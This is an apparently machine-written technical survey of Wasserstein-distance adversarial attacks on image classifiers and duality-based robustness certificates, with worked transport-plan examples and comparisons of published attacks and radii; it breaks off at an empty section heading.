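# Certifying classifiers against Wasserstein perturbations by duality, and the gap between attacks and certificates

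## Adversarial examples, certificates and the Wasserstein distance between images

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Attackers search for such alterations, and verifiers try to prove that none exists. Both must first define which alterations count, and most researchers measure an alteration by how much the individual pixels change. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness moves and how far. Shifting or rotating a picture slightly then counts as a small change. Attacks under this measure are fast to compute, but proofs that no attack exists are weak or require a lot of computation, even though both rest on the same linear optimisation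 problem.

### Classifiers, perturbation sets and certificates

A classifier takes an input x, here an image written as a list of pixel intensities, and returns a score fₖ(x) for each class k. It predicts the class with the highest score. If t is the true class, its margin over another class k is fₜ(x) − fₖ(x), and the prediction is correct if every margin is positive.

Most of the certificates in this field concern ReLU networks. A ReLU network repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and replaces every negative entry with zero. This last step, max(z, 0), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. As long as no unit switches between zero and non-zero, the network is a linear function plus a constant. But a network with l layers of w units can have up to 2^(lw) patterns of zero and non-zero units, and *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness,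 gives that figure as the worst-case complexity of several exact methods.

The perturbation set, or threat model, contains all the altered inputs the attacker may use. It is usually an ℓₚ ball, the set of inputs whose difference from the original input x has ℓₚ norm at most ε. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel. For a two-pixel image, these balls are a diamond, a disc and a square, respectively. An adversarial example is a member of the perturbation set that the classifier misclassifies.

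Whether an adversarial example exists depends on the minimum of the margin fₜ(z) − fₖ(z) over all z in the perturbation set, for each rival class k. If this minimum is positive for every rival, x is safe. Any z that an attacker tries gives an upper bound on the minimum, while a verifier computes a provable lower bound. If the lower bound is positive for every rival, the verifier has a certificate, which is a proof that no input in the set changes the decision.

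Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example. They call it complete if it certifies every input that has none. They also note that an attack, used as a verifier that certifies an input whenever it finds no adversarial example, is complete but not sound, so a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. A certificate must be sound, though some certificates guarantee this only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. In the rest of the discussion, all verifiers are sound in one of these senses. A complete verifier therefore always determines whether an adversarial example exists, while an incomplete one may fail to certify a robust input.

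Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. Approximation is also hard in general. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of a network's true robust radius. Incomplete verifiers therefore have no guarantee on how much they miss, though some miss little in practice. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a formally incomplete method that settles nearly all the instances it is given.

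Every certificate discussed later is a proof about the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed program rounds its numbers, so its output can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of the deployed version. Because these networks were deliberately sabotaged, the result is more a reason to state exactly what certificates cover than to discard them.

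### Bounding robust accuracy from both sides

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right at every point of the perturbation set. For all but small networks, it is usually infeasible to compute exactly, but it is at most the attacked accuracy, the share still classified correctly under a given attack, and at least the certified accuracy, the share proven to be classified correctly throughout the set. Both bounds may be loose, because a better attack might break more inputs and a better verifier might certify more. If an attack breaks the classifier on 30 of 100 images (counting those it misclassifies without an attack) and a verifier certifies 50, robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%, and the remaining 20 images are undecided.

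The width of the interval depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In each pair, the teacher was trained only on attacked images, while the student was trained on a mixture of attacks and provable bounds, with the teacher's internal features as an extra guide. The perturbation set was an ℓ∞ ball, in which each pixel value may change by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of its full range.

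| Network | ε | Accuracy without attack | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Student | 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, the teacher's robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between 1% and 73%, while the student's is known to within a few percentage points. The teacher may well be the more robust network, but the verifier could not prove it within the limit of 600 seconds per image. The certified accuracies were also measured on only the first 500 test images, so the two ends of each interval don't describe quite the same inputs. As a result, on another dataset, TinyImageNet, the student's certified accuracy (32.6%) is higher than its accuracy under attack (32.30%), which would be impossible if both were measured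 on the same images.

### The cost of turning one image into another

The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that goes back to Gaspard Monge in the eighteenth century. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) introduces the subject with Monge's picture of a worker shoveling a heap of sand into a new shape with the least total effort. When the distance is applied to images, pixel intensity takes the place of the sand.

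Let x be the original image, z the altered one, and suppose both have the same total intensity. A transport plan is a table Π whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the amount of intensity that moves from pixel i to pixel j. The ground cost Cᵢⱼ is the price of moving one unit from i to j, usually the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance W(x, z) is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

minimise Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ
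subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ for every j, and Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The first condition requires the total mass sent from each pixel, including any that stays in place at no cost, to equal the mass the pixel starts with. The second requires the total mass each pixel receives to equal its mass in the new image. The objective and constraints are linear in Π, so this is a linear program. It has one variable for every pair of pixels, so even a 28 × 28 image needs 614,656 variables.

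A small case can be done by hand. Take four pixels in a row with intensities x = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and let the ground cost be the distance between pixels, Cᵢⱼ = |i − j|. This image will serve as the running example. Let the altered image be z = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2). One way to get there is to take 0.1 from pixel 2 and carry it to pixel 4:

| From \ to | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sent in total |
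|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pixel 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Pixel 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Received in total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |

The plan moves 0.1 over a distance of 2, so it costs 0.2. Another plan moves 0.1 from pixel 2 to pixel 3 and a different 0.1 from pixel 3 to pixel 4, at the same cost. For pixels in a row, the minimum cost can be found without a search by summing the absolute differences between the two images' running totals. Here the totals are (0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0), which gives 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. This works because the difference after pixel i is the net amount that must cross the border between pixels i and i + 1 under any plan. The method fails in a two-dimensional image because intensity can go around the border between two pixels, so the net amount crossing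 it depends on the plan.

The Wasserstein ball around x contains all images that some plan reaches within a given budget. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, set the budget to a radius ε times the total intensity of the image, so that bright and dark images get comparable treatment. The running image has total intensity 1, and budget and radius coincide. A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the intensity by one pixel, or 5% by two. The altered image z above, at distance 0.2, is outside that ball. (Whether the total must really stay fixed, and whether pixels must stay between 0 and 1, are choices about the perturbation set.)

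Wong and colleagues use a six-pixel image to show how different a Wasserstein ball is from an ℓ∞ ball. Shifting the image one pixel to the right changes every pixel by the maximum amount, so the shift is as large as possible in ℓ∞, but it moves the intensity only one pixel. Making the image slightly greyer changes no pixel by much, but it moves intensity halfway across the image, from the left side to the right.

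This contrast holds fully only in wide enough images. Shifting the row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) is a change of 1 in ℓ∞ and 3 in transport distance, or 1 per unit of intensity. Greying the original row to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 0.9 in transport distance, or 0.3 per unit. The greying is therefore ten times smaller than the shift in ℓ∞, but only about three times smaller in transport distance. The order reverses in wider images. If a row has n pixels and half of them are white, the same greying has a transport distance of 0.05n per unit of intensity, while that of the shift is still 1, so the greying is the larger change once n exceeds 20. Common test images are 28 or 32 pixels wide, so the contrast holds for them.

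### Weak duality

Weak duality turns a linear program into a proof, because every feasible point of the dual of a maximisation problem gives an upper bound on the maximum. Suppose an attacker may move an amount a from pixel 2 to pixel 3 of the running image and an amount b from pixel 2 to pixel 4. Each unit of a uses 1 unit of the budget and lowers the classifier's margin by 2, while each unit of b uses 2 units and lowers it by 3. With a budget of 0.5 and only 0.4 of intensity available at pixel 2, the attacker maximises 2a + 3b subject to a + 2b ≤ 0.5, a + b ≤ 0.4 and a, b ≥ 0. Multiplying the budget constraint by λ ≥ 0 and the supply constraint by μ ≥ 0, then adding them, gives (λ + μ)a + (2λ + μ)b ≤ 0.5λ + 0.4μ. Whenever λ + μ ≥ 2 and 2λ + μ ≥ 3, the left side is at least 2a + 3b, so the right side caps the damage of every possible attack. The dual problem is to find the λ and μ that make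 this cap lowest. Setting λ = 2 and μ = 0 gives a cap of 1.0. Setting λ = μ = 1 gives 0.9, and no lower cap exists because the attack a = 0.3, b = 0.1 does exactly 0.9 of damage. If the margin started at 0.95, the cap of 0.9 would certify the image, but the cap of 1.0 would be too high to do so, even though it is also valid.

When a linear program has an optimum, as this one does, the best cap equals the value of the best attack. A certificate does not need the best cap, because any feasible solution to the dual gives a valid bound, even if the solver stops early or the solution is far from optimal.

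The same argument with the inequality reversed gives lower bounds on the transport cost. Peyré and Cuturi describe a haulage vendor who charges uᵢ to collect a unit at place i and vⱼ to deliver one at place j, with uᵢ + vⱼ never above the direct price Cᵢⱼ. The vendor's total bill, Σ uᵢxᵢ + Σ vⱼzⱼ, then can't exceed the cost of any transport plan. For the running image, the prices uᵢ = −i and vⱼ = j satisfy this condition, since j − i ≤ |i − j|. The bill is 2.7 − 2.5 = 0.2, so every plan from x to z costs at least 0.2.

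### Moving intensity and moving probability

"Wasserstein robustness" has two meanings in the literature. It can refer to robustness against moving intensity between pixels, as above, which produces a different image, or against moving probability between whole data points, which produces a different dataset and is studied in work on distributional robustness. Wong and colleagues distinguish their attack, which perturbs each example, from earlier work by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi that shifts the underlying data distribution.

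Suppose the data consist of two images, A and B, each with probability ½. Moving all of A's probability to an altered image at distance 0.4 uses ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 of the perturbation budget. Moving both images by 0.2 uses the same amount, as does moving half of A's probability by 0.8 and leaving the rest in place. Because the budget limits the average change over the dataset, an attacker can make larger changes where they increase the classification error most. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) constructs attacks that do this by splitting a data point's probability among several altered versions, whereas ordinary attack protocols put all of it on one. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) formulates the corresponding training goal as a model that performs well on every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the observed data. Researchers usually call this set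 of distributions an ambiguity set or a Wasserstein ball. From here on, it is called the distributional ball to distinguish it from the Wasserstein ball around a single image.

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) notes that ordinary adversarial training, which attacks each example separately, is a special case of the distributional problem. It results from capping the longest distance that any probability travels instead of the average, because each data point then has to stay inside its own ball. When the budget caps the average, a distributional guarantee limits the expected loss over a shifted dataset but not the loss on a particular image. The radii also aren't comparable, because the radius around a single image is measured in pixels travelled per unit of intensity, and the distributional radius in whatever distance between images the author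 has chosen.

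## Choosing the perturbation set to attack and certify

A Wasserstein ball depends on more than its radius. Anyone designing an attack or a certificate must also decide whether the total intensity may change, whether pixels must stay between 0 and 1, what the transport cost between pixels is, how far a unit of intensity may travel, and how to treat colour channels. Researchers have chosen differently, so two results at "radius 0.1" can concern quite different sets of images.

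Let S be the perturbation set that matters in the application. An attack that searches only part of S is still valid, because any adversarial example it finds belongs to S, but it may miss others and make the classifier look more robust than it is. A certificate that covers a set larger than S is also valid, but the proof may fail because of an image outside S that no attacker could use. If the attack instead searches a larger set, the adversarial example it finds may lie outside S, and if the certificate covers only part of S, the rest remains unproven.

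### Total intensity and pixel range

Transport plans exist only between images of equal total intensity. Wong and colleagues therefore divided each image by its own total before measuring the distance, so their distance doesn't depend on overall brightness. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) divided every pixel of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by 30. Each dimmed image is at distance 0 from its original under this definition, but the classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed images.

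This flaw in the definition doesn't affect the earlier attack, which scales its result back to the original total. It matters more for a proof. Under the literal definition, a verifier would have to cover every dimmed copy of an image, down to almost black, even at radius 0, so only a classifier whose predictions don't depend on overall brightness could pass.

The corrected ball adds two conditions:

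B(x, ε) = { z : W(x, z) ≤ ε, Σᵢ zᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢ, and 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i }

Here W is the distance after rescaling, so ε is a radius in the same sense as before. In *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Subramanyam instead allows the total to change, replacing the equality with a penalty for the mismatch. As Subramanyam points out, the resulting distances are not comparable with those of the earlier attacks, and a certificate for the corrected ball does not protect against a change in brightness.

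The limits on pixel values are easy to get wrong. A transport plan can't take more from a pixel than the pixel holds, so no value falls below 0, but several pixels can send intensity to the same place and push it above 1. Many attacks repeatedly step towards a higher classification loss, project (replace the result with the nearest image in the ball), and then clamp (set any value above 1 to 1). Clamping is harmless in an ℓₚ ball because it only brings a pixel closer to its original value.

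Clamping pixel values to [0, 1] can increase the Wasserstein distance from the original image. Take the row (0.5, 0.9, 0.6), with total intensity 2. Moving 0.3 from the first pixel to the second gives (0.2, 1.2, 0.6), at a distance of 0.3/2 = 0.15. Clamping turns this into (0.2, 1.0, 0.6), which has a total of 1.8. No transport plan connects rows with different totals, so Wu and colleagues call the distance undefined. Rescaling both rows to sum to 1, as Hu and colleagues do, gives a distance of about 0.172. This exceeds a radius of 0.15 by 15%, because the third pixel now holds a larger share of the intensity.

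The attack by Wong and colleagues often used less than half its budget, so clamping rarely pushed the images out of the ball. Stronger attacks reach the boundary. When Hu and colleagues combined their attack with the old projection and clamping, the images were 50% over budget on average and sometimes more than 200%. They fix this by projecting onto the ball and the pixel range together.

The upper limit also changes how strong an attack looks. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the strongest attack by Wu and colleagues leaves 42.6% of images correctly classified when it ignores the limit, and 63.4% after a final repair step that enforces it. The smaller set explains only part of that difference, because the attack searches the larger set and repairs the result only at the end. A search that respected the limit throughout might do better. The repair step is off by default in their published code, *wasserstein_attack.py*,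 so anyone reusing the code has to switch that step on to get valid images.

A verifier may leave out the upper limit on pixel values, since a proof for the larger set also covers the smaller one. But the proof may then fail because of an invalid image, such as one with a pixel value of 3. This is especially likely on MNIST, where many pixels are already white and so at the limit.

### Ground cost

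Wu and colleagues, like Wong and colleagues, measure a move by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, build their certificate on the city-block distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps, because a long move then splits into steps between neighbouring pixels with the same total length.

For a move of a columns and b rows, the Euclidean cost is √(a² + b²) and the city-block cost is |a| + |b|. The city-block cost is never lower, and it is at most √2 times as high, a ratio reached on diagonal moves. If an image z is within Euclidean radius r/√2 of x, the plan that achieves this radius has a city-block cost of at most √2 × r/√2 = r per unit of intensity, so z is in the city-block ball of radius r. A city-block certificate at radius r therefore covers the Euclidean ball of radius r/√2, or about 0.71r. Levine and Feizi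 report all their radii after this conversion. An adversarial example within city-block radius r is also within Euclidean radius r, so attacks need no correction when going from city-block to Euclidean cost.

Some definitions of the Wasserstein distance raise the distance between pixels to a power p. Distinct pixels are at least 1 apart, so squaring the distance never makes it smaller, and the p = 2 ball fits inside the p = 1 ball of the same radius. A proof for the p = 1 ball therefore also covers the p = 2 ball, but the converse need not hold. All radii below use p = 1.

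Levine and Feizi also prove an inclusion that lets older verifiers certify robustness to Wasserstein perturbations. Moving a unit of intensity lowers one pixel and raises another, and the unit travels at least one pixel. An image within Wasserstein radius r, once rescaled, therefore differs from the original by at most 2r in ℓ₁ norm, so a proof for the ℓ₁ ball of radius 2r is a valid Wasserstein certificate at radius r. This certificate is generally loose, because the ℓ₁ ball also contains images in which the same amount of intensity has moved across the whole picture.

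### Local transport windows

A full transport plan for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has billions of entries. Attackers usually shrink it by letting intensity move only within a small window centred on each pixel, typically 5 by 5, which leaves 25 entries per pixel. Every image such a plan produces is also in the full ball, so the attack remains valid.

A proof restricted to the window does not cover the full ball. For example, changing the row (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6) to (0.3, 0, 0, 0.7) moves 0.1 by three pixels, a Wasserstein distance of 0.3. If intensity can move at most two pixels, the last pixel can receive it only from its two black neighbours, which hold none, so it can never exceed 0.6, however large the radius. If the middle pixels were bright, they could pass intensity along in short steps, as pixel 3 can in the running example. The window therefore excludes the most perturbations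 when images have large black areas, as MNIST digits do.

When attack and proof share code, it is easy to mistakenly certify with a linear program that leaves out the long moves. Removing those moves also removes the matching constraints from the dual, so the dual optimum can drop below the true maximum over the full ball. The resulting bound looks better only because it certifies a smaller set. *wasserstein_attack.py* offers the full transport plan as an option, and a verifier should start from that version.

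### Colour channels

None of these attacks lets intensity move between the red, green and blue channels, so a proof for their perturbation set does not cover a change of hue. The written definitions combine the channels differently. Hu and colleagues rescale each channel to sum to 1 and add the three distances. Levine and Feizi rescale the whole image to sum to 1 and require each channel to keep its own total. Shifting all the intensity in every channel by one pixel therefore gives a distance of 3 under the first definition and 1 under the second.

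Let W_K be the distance within channel K after rescaling, and let s_K be that channel's share of the total intensity. The summed distance is Σ W_K, and the joint distance is Σ s_K W_K. If the shares are equal, the summed distance is exactly 3 times the joint distance. Otherwise the conversion depends on the image. A proof for the summed distance at radius r covers the joint distance only up to r times the smallest share, a radius close to zero for an image with very little blue.

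Read literally, the corrected ball still allows changes it should exclude. It fixes the total intensity over the whole image but rescales each channel separately before measuring distance. Halving the red channel and scaling up the green one to compensate, where the pixel range allows it, therefore has a distance of zero, just as dimming did under the older definition. Hu and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they state that intensity moves only within channels. Requiring every channel to keep its total, as Levine and Feizi do, rules out such changes.

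### Putting the radii on one scale

Hu and colleagues report their radii as ε multiplied by the number of pixels, without saying whether a CIFAR-10 image counts as 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels or, with its three channels, as 3,072. Their CIFAR-10 attack script, *attack_cifar_baseline.py*, suggests 3,072. It starts at a radius of 0.001 and by default raises it by 0.001 in each of 400 steps, so it stops at about 0.4. The largest reported value, 1,000, corresponds to a radius within that range if the count is 3,072 (0.33), but far above it if the count is 1,024 (0.98).

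A sample line of output in the guide to the code for *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* also fits 3,072 pixels better than 1,024. It shows 59.8% of images still correct at radius 0.005. With 3,072 pixels that radius becomes 15, and 59.8% lies between the published accuracies of 68% at radius 10 and 58% at radius 20. With 1,024 pixels it becomes 5, where the published accuracy is 76%. This check is weaker because the guide doesn't name the network behind the sample. It is also still uncertain how the attack rescales the channels. The projection is described as dividing by a single total for the whole image, and the conversion below follows that. If the attack instead used the sum over separately rescaled channels, the CIFAR-10 radii would shrink by roughly another factor of 3.

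| Work | Images | Radii as printed | Radius on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, attack | MNIST | 5 to 1,000 | 0.0064 to 1.28 |
| Hu and colleagues, attack | CIFAR-10 | 5 to 1,000 | 0.0016 to 0.33 |
| Wu and colleagues, attack | MNIST | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, attack | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| Levine and Feizi, best median certificate | MNIST | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |
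| Levine and Feizi, best median certificate | CIFAR-10 | 0.000223 | 0.000223 |

The common scale is Euclidean cost in pixels per unit of total intensity, so multiplying a radius by an image's total intensity gives the corresponding budget. The channel averages in *attack_cifar_baseline.py* are 0.4914, 0.4822 and 0.4465, so an average CIFAR-10 image has a total intensity of about 1,450. A radius of 0.005 is then a budget of about 7, enough to darken seven fully bright colour values to zero by moving their intensity to neighbouring pixels. The median certificate allows a budget of about 0.3, less than a third of what is needed to darken one such value to zero.

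### Whether the ball contains the changes that motivated it

Hu and colleagues checked whether training against Wasserstein attacks makes a network better at handling the shifts, rotations and blurs that the distance was meant to capture. They compared an ordinary network with one they had trained on their own attack, and also measured how far each change moves an image on average. These are some of their results:

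| Images | Change | Mean distance | Ordinary network | Wasserstein-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0 | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | shift by 5% of the width | 1.0 | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| MNIST | shift by 20% of the width | 4.2 | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| MNIST | rotation by 20° | 1.5 | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| MNIST | blur, 7 pixels wide | 1.6 | 62.4% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0 | 94.8% | 84.4% |
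| CIFAR-10 | shift by 20% of the width | 3.7 | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation by 20° | 2.8 | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | blur, 3 pixels wide | 0.8 | 35.1% | 69.5% |

The training mostly made things worse. Hu and colleagues name blur on CIFAR-10 as the only case where it helped, although the network also did better on the 20° rotation. They suspect that the defence doesn't reach a large enough radius, and the distances support this. A 5% shift of an MNIST digit has a mean distance of 1.0, about 76 times the median radius that Levine and Feizi certify. On CIFAR-10, even the mildest rotation and blur tested are at a distance of 0.8, about 3,600 times the median certified radius.

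Better proofs may not close this gap. Shifting a digit one pixel across a black background moves its centre of mass by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance between the two images is at least 1 per unit of intensity. A ball must therefore have a radius of at least 1 to contain the shift. But a ball of radius 1 also lets the attacker move a tenth of the ink ten pixels, which is plausibly enough to turn some 4s into 9s. If so, a classifier should change its answer on those images, and no certificate of radius 1 should exist for the original 4s. Wu (2020) acknowledges in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* that large budgets can change what an image shows under any threat model, and some of the thesis's own adversarial examples seem to do so.

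If shifts are the only concern, the Wasserstein ball is the wrong set, because shifts can be checked directly. An image can be shifted by up to two whole pixels in each direction in only 25 ways, including no shift, and running the classifier on each one shows exactly whether any of them changes the prediction. The ball makes more sense when the alterations are small, local and hard to list in advance.

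Hu and colleagues suggest an intermediate set that would allow only smooth movements. One version limits the variance of the displacement across the transport plan. In a pure shift, every unit of intensity moves by the same amount in the same direction, so the variance is zero, while redrawing a single stroke makes the variance high. But the variance subtracts the square of the average displacement, so a limit on it is not a convex constraint. If it were added, the problem would no longer be the linear program that both the attack and the dual bound depend on.

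## Computing the attack

An attacker wants to find the image in the Wasserstein ball that maximizes the classifier's loss. Training minimizes this loss, which grows as the true class's score drops relative to the other classes' scores. The loss can have many local maxima, so attackers settle for an image with high loss, even if another image in the ball has a higher one. Most use projected gradient ascent. Each step moves the image along the gradient of the loss, then projects the result w to the nearest image z in the ball.

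In an ℓ∞ ball, the projection only clips each pixel to its allowed interval. In a Wasserstein ball, it is an optimisation problem over transport plans:

minimise ½ Σⱼ (wⱼ − zⱼ)²
subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ, Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ, Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ ≤ δ and Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0, where δ is the budget.

For an MNIST digit this problem has more than 600,000 variables, and the attack must solve it after every step. The attacks published from 2019 to 2021 differ mostly in how they avoid that computation.

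### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues rescale the image to sum to 1, so the budget equals the radius ε, and add an entropy term, γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, to the objective. This term favours plans that spread each pixel's intensity over many destinations. It also gives the optimal plan a simple form:

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + βⱼ − λCᵢⱼ − 1)

There is one number αᵢ for each sending pixel, one βⱼ for each receiving pixel, and a single λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price on transport. These are the dual variables of the problem. The algorithm updates them in turn until they settle:

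1. αᵢ ← log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(βⱼ − λCᵢⱼ − 1). Pixel i now sends out exactly what it holds.
2. βⱼ ← wⱼ/γ − L((1/γ) exp(wⱼ/γ) Σᵢ exp(αᵢ − λCᵢⱼ − 1)), where L is the Lambert function, the inverse of u·eᵘ. Pixel j now receives exactly its value in the new image, zⱼ = wⱼ − γβⱼ.
3. λ ← max(0, λ + (Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ − ε) / Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ²Πᵢⱼ). This is a Newton step, which raises the price if the plan is over budget and lowers it if the plan is under.

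The name comes from Sinkhorn's algorithm, an older method for computing transport plans with an entropy term.

Hu and colleagues added the upper limit on pixel values to this scheme. Each pixel gets a further dual variable φⱼ, and the new image becomes zⱼ = wⱼ − γ(βⱼ + φⱼ). This variable is zero unless the pixel would exceed the limit, in which case it lowers the pixel to the limit. With this constraint, an attack on the MNIST test set took 78 minutes on one P100 graphics card instead of 34. Starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous one cut this to 38 minutes. The iteration stops only when the plan is at most about 1% over the radius and the total intensity is within 0.01 of 1.

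### Why the first attack was weak

The budget limits the transport cost of the plan Π, but the entropy term makes Π use part of that budget on movements that cancel out. For example, if pixels 2 and 3 of the running image (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) each send 0.05 of intensity to the other, the transport cost is 0.1, the whole budget at radius 0.1, yet the image doesn't change. A plan that spreads every pixel's intensity over its neighbours contains many such swaps, so the Wasserstein distance between its image and the original is smaller than the plan's transport cost.

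Wu and colleagues measured how much closer to the center projected Sinkhorn's output is than the correct projection. They drew two random images of 20 × 20 pixels, at Wasserstein distance 0.797 from each other, and projected one onto balls around the other. For a ball of radius 0.5, the correct projection is at distance 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn returned images at distances 0.267, 0.402 and 0.437 as they reduced the entropy weight γ, while the number of iterations rose from 28 to 205. At γ = 0.00005 the computation failed numerically. For a ball of radius 1, the image being projected is already inside and should be left unchanged, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to distance 0.555 at best.

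This second error does the most harm in an attack. If each projection pulls the image back towards the centre, small gradient steps make no progress, and Wu and colleagues found that the attack barely lowered accuracy unless the steps were very large. Large steps make the search erratic. On 100 MNIST digits, the images from projected Sinkhorn ended at an average distance of 0.11, little more than a fifth of the allowed radius of 0.5.

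The entropy term probably also explains why the perturbations follow the outlines of objects, as Wong and colleagues had noticed. When every pixel spreads some of its intensity to its neighbours, the effect cancels in flat regions and changes the image only at edges. Wu and colleagues reproduced the pattern in one of their attacks by raising γ from 0.001 to 10. With little entropy, the perturbations moved only a few pixels and showed no outlines.

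### Exact projection with one multiplier

Wu and colleagues avoid the entropy term in the projection by searching over transport plans instead of images. The column sums of a plan Π give the altered image, so the attacker can maximise the loss over Π, subject to the row sums, the budget and Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0. The derivative of the loss with respect to every entry in column j is gⱼ, its derivative with respect to pixel j. A gradient step of size η turns Π into a table G with entries Πᵢⱼ + ηgⱼ, and the attack must then find the valid plan nearest to G.

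Only the budget links the rows of this problem. Wu and colleagues replace it with a penalty λ on transport, so each row can be solved separately by finding the non-negative row with sum xᵢ that is nearest to row i of G − λC. Sorting the entries gives this row exactly. Bisection then finds the right λ. If the resulting plan exceeds the budget, λ is too low, and if it falls below the budget, λ is too high (or λ = 0 is already enough).

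This example uses the running image with a budget of 0.1 and a loss that depends only on pixel 4, so g = (0, 0, 0, 1). The attack starts from the plan that leaves everything in place and takes a step of 0.2. At λ = 0, the nearest plan moves 0.1 from each of the first three pixels to the fourth, at distances 3, 2 and 1, for a total transport cost of 0.6, which is over the budget. Raising λ shrinks the longest moves fastest. The upper bound on λ is 1.2 here, so bisection tries 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075, which places the answer between the last two. It converges to λ = 0.08, where pixel 1 sends nothing, pixel 2 sends 0.02 and pixel 3 sends 0.06. The transport cost is then 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.1, and the new image is (0.1, 0.38, 0.34, 0.18).

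In the paper's experiments, bisection usually stopped after 15 halvings. The paper recommends using the transport plan at the upper end of the final interval, because a multiplier that is slightly too high keeps the plan within budget.

The separate repair step for pixels above 1 adds one multiplier per pixel and alternates between bisection on λ and gradient steps on the new multipliers. A few hundred rounds give an image that is valid to about three decimals, but this is too slow to repeat after every gradient step of the attack.

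### Frank-Wolfe with a linear step

The second attack by Wu and colleagues uses the Frank-Wolfe method. At each iteration, it replaces the loss by its linear approximation at the current plan, finds the plan Π̂ in the permitted set that maximises this approximation, and moves part of the way towards Π̂. The permitted set is convex, so the new plan is also in the set and needs no projection. At iteration t the attack moves a fraction 2/(t + 1) of the way, so there is no step size to tune.

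In the example above, the linear step uses the whole budget on the most efficient move, 0.1 from pixel 3 to pixel 4, producing (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2). Pixel 4 gains 0.1, compared with 0.08 from the single projected step. The linear step maximizes a linear function over the Wasserstein ball, which is the same problem that must be solved for a dual certificate.

The right price on transport doesn't always determine the plan. At a price of exactly 1, moving a unit from pixel 3 to pixel 4 gains 1 and costs 1, so every amount from 0 to 0.4 looks equally good. Only 0.1 is correct, and a rounding error could send all 0.4 and exceed the budget fourfold. To break such ties, Wu and colleagues add a small entropy term here too, and each pixel then divides its intensity smoothly among the destinations:

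Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ exp((gⱼ − λCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ exp((gₖ − λCᵢₖ)/γ)

With their setting of γ = 0.001, the dual variable in the example settles at about 1.0011, and a quarter of pixel 3's intensity moves, which is the required 0.1. The entropy term makes the linear step approximate, as Wu notes in the thesis, but an imperfect linear step only slows the search a little and doesn't keep pulling the image back to the centre.

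### Gradient steps on flows

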